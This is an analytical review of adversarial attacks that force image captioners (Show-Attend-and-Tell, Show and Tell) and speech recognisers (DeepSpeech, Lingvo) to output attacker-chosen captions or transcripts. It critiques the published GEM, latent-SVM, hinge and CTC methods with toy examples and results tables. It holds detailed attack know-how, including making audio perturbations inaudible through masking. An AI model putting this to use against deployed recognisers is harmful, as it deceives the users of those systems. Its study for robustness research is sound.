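### Does the E step look ahead?

Whether $q$ gives "man" a high rank depends on whether the E step takes the later words into account. Minimising the KL gap with respect to one factor, while the other factors stay the same, gives

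$$\ln q_t(k) = \text{const} + \mathbb{E}_q\left[\ln P(k \mid S_{<t})\right] + \sum_{u>t} \mathbb{E}_q\left[\ln P(S_u \mid S_{<u},\, S_t = k)\right]$$

The first expectation measures how well word $k$ follows the earlier words. The sum measures how well the later words, both fixed and free, follow $k$. For "dog" in the toy captioner, these terms are ln 0.6 and ln 0.3, and for "cat" they are ln 0.4 and ln 0.9. Normalising gives "dog" probability 1/3 and "cat" probability 2/3, which is the exact posterior.

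The update that Xu and colleagues print contains only the first expectation:

$$q_t(k) \propto \exp\left(\mathbb{E}_q\left[\ln P(k \mid S_{<t})\right]\right)$$

Their formula for the KL gap sums over all positions, so it includes the term in which "sits" follows the first word. But when they take the derivative for one factor, they keep only that position's own term, and they compute the factors in order from the first position to the last. On this reading, the E step ignores the fixed words that come later, so it gives "dog" 0.6 and "cat" 0.4, as if "sits" were not part of the target.

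This affects the next M step. For each pair of competing words, the table lists the derivative of that step's weighted average with respect to the logit gap between them.

| | Exact posterior | Printed update |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate for "dog" and "cat" | 0.33, 0.67 | 0.60, 0.40 |
| Lower bound | −0.62 | −0.76 |
| KL gap | 0 | 0.15 |
| Push toward "cat" over "dog" | 0.27 | 0 |
| Push toward "sits" over "runs" after "dog" | 0.23 | 0.42 |
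| Push toward "sits" over "runs" after "cat" | 0.07 | 0.04 |

The push on the first word is zero whatever the numbers, because it equals the estimate minus the model's current probability, and the printed update sets these equal. The M step then mostly raises the probability of "sits" after "dog". This still increases the marginal likelihood, but under greedy decoding "dog sits" needs about twice the perturbation that "cat sits" does.

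With a large vocabulary, keeping only the three currently most probable words also shifts weight to them from the discarded words, so the M step makes them even more probable. This does not help if none of the three fits the later fixed words.

When an earlier word is uncertain, averaging logarithms can also favor a word that is unlikely after every candidate. Suppose that "fire" and "stop" each have an estimated probability of one half. "Truck" has a probability of 0.9 after "fire" and 0.001 after "stop", "sign" has the reverse, and "light" has 0.05 after both. The average logarithm corresponds to a probability of 0.03 for "truck" and "sign" but 0.05 for "light", so the printed update ranks "light" first.

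One of Xu and colleagues' examples fits this reading. They attacked a photograph of a bathroom with GEM, fixing "riding" as the third word, after an opening "a", and the captioner wrote "A small riding on a boat in a bathroom". "Small" often follows "a" in captions but rarely comes before "riding". An estimate that took the upcoming "riding" into account should have shifted weight to words such as "man". The example is not proof, because an attack with a better estimate could also produce this caption if "small" was hard to displace.

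This reading is based on the printed equations, and the program that Xu and colleagues released may compute the estimate differently. If the program follows the equations, fixing it would take little extra computation, because the M step already calculates the probability of each word in each combination it keeps. Multiplying these probabilities within each combination and normalising the results would give the exact posterior among those combinations, including the dependencies between free words that a product of separate word distributions cannot express. This would not recover the words already cut, so the program would also have to take the later positions into account when choosing the three words.

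### One filling against one rival

The latent structural SVM avoids the sum. Yu and Joachims (2009) developed it in *Learning Structural SVMs with Latent Variables* to train models when part of the relevant information is missing. In one task, a model predicted whether a stretch of yeast DNA could start the copying of a chromosome. A short pattern in the DNA was responsible, but laboratory methods could not locate it precisely, so its position was the hidden variable. In the attack on captioners, the free words are the hidden variables, and the perturbation changes instead of the model's parameters.

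The objective extends the structured hinge loss, which compares the correct output with the strongest rival, to targets with free words:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \lambda\|\delta\|_2^2 + \max_{\hat{S}}\left[\ln P(\hat{S} \mid I+\delta) + \Delta(\hat{S})\right] - \max_{S_{\mathcal{H}}} \ln P(S_{\mathcal{O}}, S_{\mathcal{H}} \mid I+\delta)$$

The penalty $\Delta(\hat{S})$ is a constant $\zeta$ times the number of fixed positions at which the caption $\hat{S}$ has a wrong word. It ignores the free positions, so the attack doesn't need a margin over captions that differ from its filling only in free words. The last term takes the most probable filling, and the middle term finds the caption with the highest sum of log probability and penalty. This search is called loss-augmented inference. With $\zeta = 1$ and the target "_ sits", the toy captioner gives:

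| Caption | Log probability | Penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog sits | −1.715 | 0 | −1.715 |
| dog runs | −0.868 | 1 | 0.132 |
| cat sits | −1.022 | 0 | −1.022 |
| cat runs | −3.219 | 1 | −2.219 |

The strongest rival is "dog runs", with 0.132, and the best filling is "cat sits", with −1.022. The loss is the difference, 1.15.

Xu and colleagues describe this method as maximising a margin between marginal likelihoods, but their formula compares individual captions. In the toy captioner, "sits" has a higher marginal likelihood than "runs" (0.54 to 0.46), but the most likely caption with "sits" is less likely than the best one with "runs" (0.36 to 0.42). Since decoding returns an individual caption, the formula describes the attacker's problem better than their description does.

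Unlike the marginal likelihood, the formula also guarantees that the model's most probable caption has every fixed word in place once the loss falls below $\zeta$. That caption is one of the candidates in the middle term, and no filling of the target is more probable, so the loss is at least as large as the caption's penalty. A single wrong word at a fixed position makes that penalty at least $\zeta$. In the toy captioner, a perturbation that shrinks the lead of "dog" over "cat" by $d$ lowers the loss to $1.15 - d$. The loss drops below 1 when $d$ passes 0.15, which is also where "cat sits" overtakes "dog runs". Beam search then outputs "cat sits", but greedy decoding does so only when $d$ reaches 0.41.

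Xu and colleagues minimise the objective in three steps:

1. Fill the free words with the present perturbation.
2. Find the strongest rival by loss-augmented inference.
3. Update the perturbation to raise the log probability of the filled target and lower that of the rival.

The algorithm repeats the second and third steps up to ten times before returning to the first, and it runs this whole cycle at most ten times. Each update uses only two captions, so the computation it requires grows in proportion to the caption's length, while the computation GEM requires triples with each additional free word.

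In Yu and Joachims' original method, alternating in this way provably lowers the objective every time and converges to a local minimum or a saddle point. The proof applies because their score is linear in the parameters, which makes the objective a difference of two convex functions. A caption's log probability is not linear in the pixels, so the proof doesn't cover the attack. Local minima were a mild problem even in the linear case, but when Yu and Joachims ran the method from ten random starting points on the DNA task, they found that a few restarts were enough. An attacker could similarly restart from different fillings.

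### Filling and searching from left to right

The best filling and the strongest rival are both maximums over an enormous number of captions, so Xu and colleagues approximate each in a single left-to-right pass. At a free position, they choose the most probable word given the words chosen so far. At a fixed position, they use the dictated word for the filling. For the rival, they add $\zeta$ to the log probability of every word except the dictated one, then choose the word with the highest result.

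In the toy captioner, this procedure finds the right rival, "dog runs", but fills the free position with the wrong word. It picks "dog" because 0.6 is more than 0.4, and then has to add "sits". "Dog sits" has half the probability of "cat sits", and the loss is 1.85 instead of 1.15. Because the rival also begins with "dog", the first word's contributions cancel and the gradient does not promote "cat". GEM chooses the same higher-loss caption if its E step does not look ahead.

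In one failed attack on Show-Attend-and-Tell, Xu and colleagues gave the latent structural SVM the target "A _ of people playing _ game of soccer", and the output was "A small of people playing soccer in a field". They explain that the second free word became "soccer" because "playing soccer" is a common phrase, and that "game of soccer" almost never follows it in the training captions. The word "a" would have fit there, but a search that does not look ahead would not favor it. In another failure, the target had "is" and "in" with one free word between them. The captioner wrote "A man is holding a brothers in his hand", keeping "holding" from the original caption. "In" rarely follows "holding", but it would easily have followed "standing".

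A poor filling makes the attack harder, but it can only increase the loss, so a loss below $\zeta$ still guarantees that the most probable caption meets the target. Missing the strongest rival is more serious, because the calculated loss is then too low. For example, the toy captioner's output already meets the target "_ runs". The strongest rival is "cat sits", and the true loss is 0.85. The left-to-right search starts with "dog" and finds only "dog sits", which gives a loss of 0.15. Once "runs" gains another 0.15 over "sits" after "dog", the search finds no rival and the loss is zero. "Dog runs" then leads "cat sits" by only 0.20, although the intended margin is 1.

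This weakness is well known in structural SVMs. In *Training Structural SVMs When Exact Inference Is Intractable*, Finley and Joachims call greedy searches "undergenerating" and compare them with relaxations, which search a larger set that includes fractional outputs. They found that relaxations had better theoretical properties and were more robust in experiments. They also point out that many of the usual guarantees no longer hold when the search is approximate. They trained Markov random fields in which every pair of variables interacts, so their experiments are only indirect evidence about captioners.

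$\zeta$ does not appear in the gradient, so it affects the perturbation only through the choice of rival. At each fixed position, the search for a rival picks a wrong word unless the dictated word is at least $e^{\zeta}$ times as probable as the strongest alternative. This factor is 2.7 for $\zeta = 1$, about 150 for 5 and about 22,000 for 10. Above a certain point, the rival has a wrong word at nearly every fixed position, and raising $\zeta$ further should make little difference. This agrees with Xu and colleagues' results for complete targets, where the mean distortion at their usual trade-off constant was 5.170 with $\zeta = 5$ and 5.174 with $\zeta = 10$. The model would seldom write a caption with so many wrong words, so lowering the probability of such a rival does little to help the attack. This may be why a smaller $\zeta$ worked better.

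### A margin for the sentence or for each word

For the target "_ sits", Chen and colleagues' hinge loss would have a single term for "sits", and that term's value would depend on the first word the attacker feeds to the decoder.

| | Filling "dog sits" | Filling "cat sits" |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-sentence loss, $\zeta = 1$ | 1.85 | 1.15 |
| Hinge term for "sits", margin 1 | 0.85 | −1 |
| Perturbation needed under greedy decoding | 0.85 | 0.41 |

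With "cat" as the first word, the hinge term is already at its minimum, so the search stops. The captioner still outputs "dog runs" because nothing in the loss makes the decoder choose "cat". The attacker could add a second hinge term for "cat", but this would force "cat" to score higher than "dog" even if a caption starting with "dog" could meet the target. The whole-sentence loss doesn't need this extra term because it compares "cat sits" with "dog runs", and raising the score of "cat" above that of "dog" is the most direct way to reduce the difference.

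This advantage depends on finding "cat sits". With the left-to-right filling, "dog sits" and "dog runs" differ only in the last word. The whole-sentence loss is therefore the gap of 0.85 between "runs" and "sits" plus the penalty of 1. It has the same gradient as the hinge term after "dog", and both losses stop changing once "sits" leads by 1.

The same stopping rule holds for longer captions. If every dictated word leads its strongest alternative by $\zeta$, given the filling's earlier words, the rival search picks the same words as the filling. The two captions are then identical, so their gradients cancel. Greedy decoding also outputs this caption, because each dictated word ranks first and the filling already uses the top word at each free position. Left-to-right searches are therefore a reasonable match for greedy decoding.

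Before that point, the two losses can still have gradients that point in different directions. When a rival sentence has a wrong word at an early fixed position, the whole-sentence loss also lowers the probabilities of the rival's later words and raises those of the target's later words, even if the target's words are already well ahead. A per-word hinge acts only on target words that have not reached the margin.

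Filling the free positions with a beam search would preserve the benefit of the whole-sentence margin. In the toy captioner, a beam of two keeps both "dog" and "cat" until "sits" is added, then selects "cat sits". A longer caption may need a wider beam, since a word that suits a fixed word several positions later has to stay in the beam until the search reaches the fixed word.

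## Are partial targets easier to reach than complete ones?

Any perturbation that produces a complete caption also produces every word in it, so a partial target never needs a larger perturbation than the caption it comes from. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, however, attacks usually failed more often when some words were left free.

Their 5,000 complete captions and the six partial targets from each make 35,000 targets for each captioner and method. The opening word, which is usually "a", was never one of the words they chose to free or fix. They ran both GEM and the latent SVM with a trade-off constant equivalent to $c = 10$. These are the results on Show-Attend-and-Tell, from the strictest target to the loosest:

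| Target | GEM: success | GEM: mean distortion | Latent SVM: success | Latent SVM: mean distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete caption | 99.3% | 4.28 | 98.1% | 5.17 |
| One free word | 91.5% | 4.50 | 91.3% | 5.46 |
| Two free words | 75.9% | 4.69 | 84.7% | 5.71 |
| Three free words | 56.0% | 4.86 | 75.3% | 5.87 |
| Three fixed words | 89.2% | 3.66 | 70.8% | 5.87 |
| Two fixed words | 86.2% | 3.56 | 73.1% | 5.68 |
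| One fixed word | 89.1% | 3.03 | 85.0% | 5.25 |

The distortions are $\ell_2$ norms with pixels from 0 to 1, and the averages include failed attempts.

### Putting the missing words back

When GEM attacked partial targets with three gaps directly, it succeeded 56.0% of the time, with a mean distortion of 4.86. An attacker can instead fill the gaps with the original words and run GEM on the complete target, which would succeed at least 99.3% of the time, with a mean distortion of 4.28.

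GEM missed 2,198 of the 5,000 partial targets that left three words free, but only 37 of the complete captions. So for at least 2,161 of the missed partial targets, the complete attack had produced an image that met the partial target. Success dropped because of a weakness in the search, not because partial targets are harder to reach.

In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, a photograph of people eating at a table, the partial target also led to more distortion than the complete one. GEM made the captioner write "A woman sitting at a table with a cell phone" with a distortion of 2.68. When they left the words "a" and "with" unspecified, the captioner wrote the same sentence, but the distortion was 3.63.

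The average distortions are harder to compare because they include failures. Successful attacks on targets with three free words could have needed less distortion than those on complete targets, but only if the failures averaged more than about 5.6. The results for other trade-off constants are stronger evidence. At $c = 1$, GEM's complete attack succeeded 94.0% of the time with a mean distortion of 1.69, a higher success rate and a lower distortion than any partial attack in the table. Partial attacks might also need less distortion at $c = 1$, but Xu and colleagues did not publish results for them at that setting.

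Restoring the missing words is easy in this experiment because every partial target came from a known caption. An attacker who starts with only "is" and "holding" has to find a full sentence that the captioner can generate. One way is to look for a match among its captions for other photographs. A badly chosen sentence could be harder to reach than the partial target, so the 99.3% applies only to the original captions.

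*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that altered images made LLaVA, a vision-language model, produce target captions close to 100% of the time when it used its original image encoder. An attacker who wants only a few words from one of those captions can use the same altered image.

### A precedent from image classifiers

Attacks on classifiers show a similar gap between what is easier in theory and what works in practice. An untargeted attack should be easier than a targeted one because it accepts any wrong label rather than a single chosen one. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, replaced the untargeted loss with a series of targeted ones, aiming at a different wrong label at each restart.

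One experiment compared an untargeted attack with a label-by-label attack on random linear classifiers with three classes, using inputs for which some permitted perturbation causes a misclassification. With two restarts, the untargeted attack found such a perturbation 96.16% of the time, and the label-by-label attack always did. The untargeted loss follows whichever wrong label currently scores highest, even if no permitted perturbation can make the classifier predict that label. When only one of the two wrong labels was reachable, the untargeted attack's success rate fell to 92.39%.

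Gowal and colleagues prove that the label-by-label attack is optimal for linear models, given enough restarts, but they also construct nonlinear examples where the untargeted attack does better. On a widely used classifier of handwritten digits, their tuned untargeted attack left 88.21% of images correctly classified, and the label-by-label attack left 88.36%. The untargeted attack was therefore slightly stronger. Aiming at stricter targets is worth trying but does not always help. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, gives similar advice.

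The guide also recommends running several attacks on each example and counting the example as broken if any of them succeeds. If Xu and colleagues had scored their partial targets this way and included the complete attack, every row for Show-Attend-and-Tell would have a success rate of at least 99.3%. Researchers in this field often mistake a failed search for a robust model. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) cites 13 defences whose robustness had been overestimated even though published testing guidelines were available.

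### Why do free words make the search worse?

Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to uncertainty. Each free word makes the caption less predictable, which affects the fixed words that follow. This plausibly explains why the search fails. It is also compatible with the nesting argument, because it concerns how hard a suitable perturbation is to find, not whether one exists.

But uncertainty cannot be the whole explanation, because with the same three free words GEM drops 43 percentage points and the latent SVM only 23. One difference is that GEM averages over up to 27 ways of filling the three gaps, so much of its optimization may go toward sentences the captioner would never produce. The latent SVM concentrates on one sentence, which makes it more like the complete attack. But this difference does not explain the last three rows of the table, where most of the caption is free and GEM does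 better.

The number of free words also doesn't predict difficulty well. GEM reached targets with one fixed word 89.1% of the time, even though almost the whole caption is free. Words after the last fixed one do not matter, and the fixed words come from the second to seventh positions, so on average only two or three free words separate the opening word from a single fixed one. The attack also has to get only that one word right, whereas a ten-word caption with three free words requires seven. When GEM failed on targets with three free words, its outputs still had about 54% of the fixed words in place on average.

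Xu and colleagues found no clear relationship between performance and the number of fixed words. They suggest that extra fixed words add requirements but also reduce the uncertainty from the words left free.

GEM's distortion does fall when only one word is fixed, to 29% below the figure for a complete caption. This drop is consistent with the nesting argument but may have other causes. A complete caption contributes a loss term for every word, while a single fixed word contributes essentially one. With the same $c$, the single word therefore carries less weight relative to the distortion penalty, which may be enough to produce a smaller perturbation. Some targets may also have been met before the attack began, for example if the fixed word was "man" in second position and the original caption already started with "A man". Xu and colleagues do not mention excluding such cases.

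### Fixed positions and keywords

Chen and colleagues' keyword targets are looser still, because a keyword may appear at any position. Their distortions use a different pixel scale, a different captioner and a separate search for $c$ on each image, so the absolute figures are not comparable with those of Xu and colleagues. A fairer comparison divides each distortion by the distortion that the same method needed for a complete caption:

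| Method | One word | Two words | Three words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed positions, GEM | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Fixed positions, latent SVM | 1.02 | 1.10 | 1.14 |
| Keywords, hinge loss | 0.72 | 1.07 | 1.19 |
| Keywords, log-probability loss | 0.71 | 1.09 | 1.14 |

Seven of the twelve ratios are above 1, although none would be with an ideal search on the same images and captions. Attacks targeting three keywords used 14% to 19% more distortion than attacks targeting a full caption.

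With three of the four methods, forcing a single word takes a perturbation about 30% smaller than forcing a complete caption. Chen and colleagues' keyword attacks agree with GEM, and they averaged only over successes and adjusted $c$ for each image, which removes some of the doubts about GEM's figure. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that one word takes a smaller perturbation than a sentence. For two or three words, the methods disagree. A looser target allows a smaller perturbation, but the lack of a complete sentence to guide the search may outweigh that advantage.

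### Results on the other captioners

Xu and colleagues repeated the attacks on a captioner trained by reinforcement learning and on Show and Tell, which they tried with two different encoders. Each cell gives the success rate of GEM, then that of the latent SVM:

| Captioner | Complete | One free | Three free | Three fixed | One fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 99.2%, 98.0% | 91.7%, 91.6% | 51.8%, 76.0% | 78.4%, 82.9% | 63.4%, 56.9% |
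| Show and Tell, Inception-v3 | 44.0%, 49.2% | 50.3%, 58.1% | 34.1%, 39.8% | 49.6%, 22.7% | 46.1%, 28.7% |
| Show and Tell, ResNet-101 | 34.3%, 36.6% | 29.7%, 29.6% | 19.6%, 19.1% | 35.3%, 28.4% | 38.2%, 30.8% |

On the captioner trained by reinforcement learning, a single fixed word is among the hardest targets to reach, even though it constrains the output least. Both methods succeed over 98% of the time with complete captions but fail on more than a third of the single words. For the latent SVM on single words, Xu and colleagues report a success rate of 56.9% and a recall of 65.0%. One of these figures is doubtful, because the output either contains the word or doesn't, so the two have to be equal.

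Attacks on Show and Tell have much lower success rates throughout. Show and Tell with the Inception-v3 encoder is the only captioner on which leaving one word of the target unspecified helped both methods. Specifying that word would not improve the result, because the attack with a complete target is weak on this model.

Xu and colleagues attribute Show and Tell's low rates to how it receives the image. The other two captioners receive image features at every step, so the gradient from each word has a direct path back to the image. Show and Tell receives the image only once, at the start, so the gradient from the seventh word must pass back through all the earlier steps. They therefore expected later words to be harder to control. Success did fall with position, both for complete captions and for single fixed words.

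This trend is weak evidence for their explanation, because success would probably fall with position in any captioner. In a complete caption, one early mistake can shift or change everything after it. When only one word is fixed, placing it later leaves more free words before it. Xu and colleagues published the breakdown by position only for Show and Tell, so readers cannot check whether success falls more steeply in that model than in others.

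When Show and Tell used ResNet-101, the same encoder as the other two captioners, GEM's success rate on complete captions was 34.3%, compared with more than 99% on the other two. The encoder alone therefore cannot explain the difference. The other two also have an attention mechanism, which Show and Tell lacks.

Even if the explanation is correct, it does not mean that Show and Tell is robust, because Chen and colleagues' attack succeeded 95.8% of the time on their own copy of the model. The low rates probably depend on the search settings and the particular trained copy as well as the model's design.

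One of the distortions reported for Show and Tell may be a misprint. With Inception-v3, the latent SVM's mean distortion is 1.76 for complete captions, but between 4.55 and 4.93 for the six partial targets. A separate table in Xu and colleagues' supplement gives about 3.8 for complete-caption attacks by the same method on Show and Tell.

### The trade-off constant and the margin

Besides $c$, the latent SVM has a second setting, $\zeta$, the penalty for each wrong word in a rival caption. The table gives its success rates for complete captions on Show-Attend-and-Tell, with mean distortions in brackets and GEM in the last row for comparison:

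| Setting | $c = 1$ | $c = 10$ | $c = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\zeta = 0.1$ | 77.1% (2.12) | 93.5% (4.15) | 97.3% (6.22) |
| $\zeta = 0.5$ | 91.6% (2.26) | 98.2% (4.53) | 98.7% (7.42) |
| $\zeta = 1$ | 92.5% (2.51) | 98.1% (5.17) | 98.2% (8.21) |
| $\zeta = 5$ | 80.8% (3.22) | 96.6% (5.17) | 89.3% (10.13) |
| $\zeta = 10$ | 80.3% (3.22) | 95.6% (5.17) | 89.6% (10.13) |
| GEM | 94.0% (1.69) | 99.3% (4.28) | 99.5% (7.67) |

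Xu and colleagues conclude that 0.5 is the best value of $\zeta$, but at $c = 1$ their usual value of 1 did slightly better, though with more distortion. The two settings also interact. With $\zeta = 5$, raising $c$ from 10 to 100 nearly doubles the distortion and lowers the success rate by seven points. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* treats this pattern as a warning sign, because an attack that is allowed to change the image more should never succeed less often. Here too, the failures come from the attack's search rather than the captioner.

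### Is either method better?

The latent SVM is faster than GEM. It took 28 seconds per image on Show-Attend-and-Tell, compared with 95 for GEM. The times were 25 and 81 seconds on the captioner trained by reinforcement learning, and 15 and 36 seconds on Show and Tell with Inception-v3. Xu and colleagues say GEM is slower because it sums over many fillings. But they measured these times on complete captions, which have no gaps to fill, so the difference more likely comes from the number of updates or the implementation. They give no times for partial targets, where the sum would slow GEM down further.

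Xu and colleagues decline to name a better method, because the results depend on $c$ for both methods and also on $\zeta$ for the latent SVM. They could have been less cautious about complete captions on Show-Attend-and-Tell, because for every latent SVM entry in the last table, GEM has a setting with a higher success rate and lower distortion. Their caution is justified for partial targets, which they tested at only one setting. With two or three free words, the latent SVM succeeds more often but needs more distortion, and a different $c$ could change either figure.

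On complete captions, GEM succeeded more often than Show-and-Fool, which applies a hinge loss to each word, but needed more distortion. GEM's outputs also had more of the target words in the right position, 89% against 79%. Xu and colleagues caution that similar settings do not guarantee a fair comparison, because the objectives and optimisation methods differ. The same $c$ can favour success in one method and low distortion in another.

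## How is a speech-to-text model made to produce one complete transcript?

For a recogniser like DeepSpeech, a complete target transcript specifies every character but not when each one occurs in the recording. Many frame-by-frame labellings of the audio produce the same text, so the attacker has to either add up the probabilities of all of them or choose one. The attacker faces the same choice with the words left free in a partial caption.

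### From frames to text

An alignment assigns each frame of a recording one symbol, which can be a letter, the space or the blank. To turn an alignment into text, the recogniser merges neighbouring copies of the same symbol and then deletes the blanks. With "–" for the blank, the alignment "b e e – e – –" becomes "b e – e –" and then "bee". Deleting the blanks first would give "be" instead.

The probability of an alignment is the product of its symbols' probabilities. CTC adds up these products over all the alignments that reduce to a transcript $p$, a set written $\Pi(p)$:

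$$P(p \mid x) = \sum_{\pi \in \Pi(p)} \prod_i y^i_{\pi_i}$$

Here $y^i_k$ is the probability of symbol $k$ in frame $i$. Suppose a recording has just two frames, and in each of them "a" has a probability of 0.4 and the blank 0.6. There are four alignments:

| Alignment | Text | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| a a | a | 0.16 |
| a – | a | 0.24 |
| – a | a | 0.24 |
| – – | (nothing) | 0.36 |

The transcript "a" has a probability of 0.64, almost twice that of the empty transcript. Greedy decoding still returns the empty transcript, because the blank is the most probable symbol in both frames. A beam search that adds up the probabilities of alignments with the same text returns "a".

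In a three-second clip with 150 frames, a target of 30 characters without double letters has more than $10^{48}$ alignments. A program can still compute the sum of their probabilities exactly, because a frame's probabilities don't depend on the symbols chosen for other frames. At each frame, the program computes one running total for each of the 30 characters and the 31 possible blanks around them, which comes to about 9,000 totals for the whole clip.

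### Alignments and free words

The CTC sum is a marginal likelihood, like the sum over both ways of completing "_ sits" in the toy captioner. Unlike the sum for captions, it can be computed exactly, and so can its gradient. If $z^i_k$ is the logit of symbol $k$ in frame $i$, then

$$\frac{\partial \log P(p \mid x)}{\partial z^i_k} = \gamma^i_k - y^i_k$$

where $\gamma^i_k$ is the share of the transcript's probability that comes from alignments with $k$ in frame $i$. This share is the posterior that the E step of GEM tries to estimate. In the two-frame example, alignments with "a" in the opening frame contribute 0.40 of the 0.64, so the share is 0.625 and the gradient pushes "a" upward by 0.225. The push is the same in the other frame.

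A captioner has to output either "dog sits" or "cat sits", but the three alignments of "a" all give the same output, so a beam search can add their probabilities together. A transcript with a CTC probability above one half must be the most probable one, although greedy decoding may miss it.

### The attack with the CTC loss

Carlini and Wagner first attack DeepSpeech with the CTC loss. They solve

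$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \text{CTC-loss}(x+\delta,\, t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{dB}_x(\delta) \le \tau$$

where $t$ is the target transcript and $\text{dB}_x(\delta)$ is the loudness of the perturbation's peak relative to the recording's. Minimising the peak directly works badly, because the search often oscillates around a solution without settling. They therefore penalise the squared $\ell_2$ norm and use the peak only as a limit. The limit $\tau$ starts high. Whenever the search finds a perturbation that produces the target, they lower $\tau$ and continue from there, until the search finds no further solution.

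The attack computes the gradient through the whole recogniser, including the step that converts sound into frequency features, and uses it to adjust all the audio samples at once. Earlier work on hidden voice commands built its sounds one frame at a time.

Carlini and Wagner took 100 clips from Mozilla's Common Voice, a public collection of recorded sentences, and chose ten wrong transcripts as targets for each. All 1,000 attacks produced the exact target. The mean distortion was −31 dB, meaning the perturbation's peak was about a thirty-fifth of the recording's. They compare this to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. The 95% interval for distortion ran from −15 to −45 dB, or from about a sixth of the recording's peak to less than a hundredth.

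Each extra character in the target added 0.1 dB of distortion, but longer recordings made the attack easier. These two effects roughly cancelled out, though the researchers couldn't establish this with statistical significance. They think longer recordings help because they contain many sounds, so an attacker can suppress the unwanted ones and keep a sequence close to the target, while a short recording forces the attacker to create new sounds. The attack also worked on recordings without speech. On five-second clips of classical music, it took up to 20,000 steps instead of 5,000, with a mean distortion of −20 dB.

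### A hinge loss on one alignment

The CTC loss keeps strengthening characters that the recogniser already reads correctly. Carlini and Wagner therefore adapt the hinge loss from their attack on image classifiers. It needs to know which symbol each frame should have, so they fix one alignment $\pi$ of the target and minimise

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + \sum_i c_i \cdot \max\left\{\max_{k \neq \pi_i} y^i_k - y^i_{\pi_i},\; 0\right\}$$

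under the same kind of loudness limit. A frame stops contributing as soon as its target symbol has the highest probability. Unlike Chen and colleagues' loss for captions, this one demands no extra margin.

The formula above follows the description in Carlini and Wagner's text. Their printed formula reverses the difference, subtracting the strongest rival's probability from the target's, which must be a misprint. If the target symbol has a probability of 0.3 and a rival has 0.5, the printed loss is zero, so the search would do nothing to correct that frame. If the target symbol leads by 0.6 to 0.2, the printed loss is 0.4, and the search would reduce the lead.

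The weights $c_i$ are separate because some characters are harder to force than others. A single constant would have to be large enough for the hardest character, which would make it larger than necessary everywhere else. The paper gives no rule for setting the weights.

Carlini and Wagner first run the CTC attack and take the most probable symbol in each frame of the result as the alignment, since trying every alignment would take far too long. They then keep that alignment fixed while using the hinge loss to reduce the distortion. The mean distortion fell from −31 to −38 dB, which more than halves the peak of the perturbation.

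The two-frame example shows how this choice of alignment can make the distortion larger than necessary. Suppose greedy decoding has to output "a", the blank leads "a" by 0.405 in logits in each frame, and a change of size $d$ to one frame shrinks the lead there by $d$. Closing the gap in one frame is enough, because the alignment "a –" reduces to "a", and the $\ell_2$ distortion is then 0.405. But the CTC gradient is the same in both frames, so the search closes both gaps together and ends at "a a", with a distortion of 0.57. If "a a" is then fixed as the alignment, the hinge loss requires both changes, so the search can't reach the solution with less distortion. The latent SVM for captions isn't tied to its first choice, because it fills in the free words again after each round of updates.

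Fixing an alignment also weakens the guarantee that the attack produces the target. If the target in this example is the empty transcript and the fixed alignment is "– –", the hinge loss is zero from the start, because the blank has the highest score in both frames. Greedy decoding returns the target, but beam search returns "a". Carlini and Wagner saw the same problem on real recordings. Their hinge attack is guaranteed to work only with greedy decoding, and under beam search the transcripts were often closer to the target than to the original but didn't match the target exactly.

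The 7 dB improvement may come partly from the hinge loss, but the hinge attack also starts from a finished CTC attack and searches further, and it has to produce the target transcript only under greedy decoding. Running the CTC loss for the same number of additional steps, with the same decoder, would show how much of the gain comes from the change of loss.

DeepSpeech can output at most 50 characters per second. At that rate, every frame has to supply a character, so the target has only one alignment and the hinge loss can be used without a preliminary CTC attack. Carlini and Wagner reached this rate with a mean distortion of −18 dB, or about an eighth of the recording's peak amplitude.

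### Updating the alignment during the search

Liu, Wan and colleagues (2019), in *Weighted-Sampling Audio Adversarial Example Attack*, measured how long each stage of a CTC attack on DeepSpeech took, defining the stages by how many single-character edits still separated the transcript from the target. Going from three edits to two took 8% of the total time, from two to one 15%, and from one to none 32%, so the last three edits took more than half.

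Their attack finds the stretches of audio that correspond to the characters that are still wrong in the transcript and multiplies the perturbation there by 1.2. It locates these stretches using the current alignment, which can change during the search. Once it has succeeded, it takes smaller steps. It also works with beam search, because it keeps the CTC loss and doesn't commit to one alignment.

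On 100 Common Voice clips, Liu, Wan and colleagues produced every target exactly under beam search, with a mean distortion of −47 dB. One clip saying "this is no place for you" was transcribed as "but finally the merchant appeared and asked the boy to shear four sheep". The low distortion comes partly from a penalty on abrupt jumps in the sound, but with an ordinary $\ell_2$ penalty it was still −45 dB. With a good search for the perturbation, the CTC loss can therefore achieve lower distortion than the hinge attack's −38 dB, even against beam search, which is the harder decoder to attack.

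The gain in speed is less clear. Liu, Wan and colleagues compare their time of about four minutes per clip with the hour Carlini and Wagner needed to build a single example on the same type of graphics card. When Carlini and Wagner built ten examples at once, each took only a few minutes.

### Recognisers that write like captioners

An encoder-decoder recogniser has no alignments to add up. It writes token by token, as a captioner does, so the attack loss is the log-probability loss for a complete caption, with sound in place of the image:

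$$-\sum_j \log P(t_j \mid x+\delta,\, t_1, \dots, t_{j-1})$$

As before, the attacker feeds in the target's own tokens, and greedy decoding returns the target if and only if every token ranks first. The decoder's attention matches tokens to parts of the recording, so the attacker doesn't have to specify when each word occurs.

Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, used this loss against Lingvo, a Google recogniser with a recurrent decoder. Their main aim was to make the perturbation inaudible. A loud sound hides quieter sounds at nearby frequencies, an effect known as masking. For each short window of the recording, they calculated a threshold $\theta_x(k)$ at every frequency $k$, below which a listener should hear no added sound. With $\bar p_\delta(k)$ for the perturbation's power at that frequency,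 the penalty is the average over all frequencies of

$$\max\{\bar p_\delta(k) - \theta_x(k),\; 0\}$$

This is a hinge loss on the distortion instead of the output. Once a sound is below the threshold, making it quieter doesn't reduce the loss any further, so a perturbation can be fairly loud in total and still go unheard.

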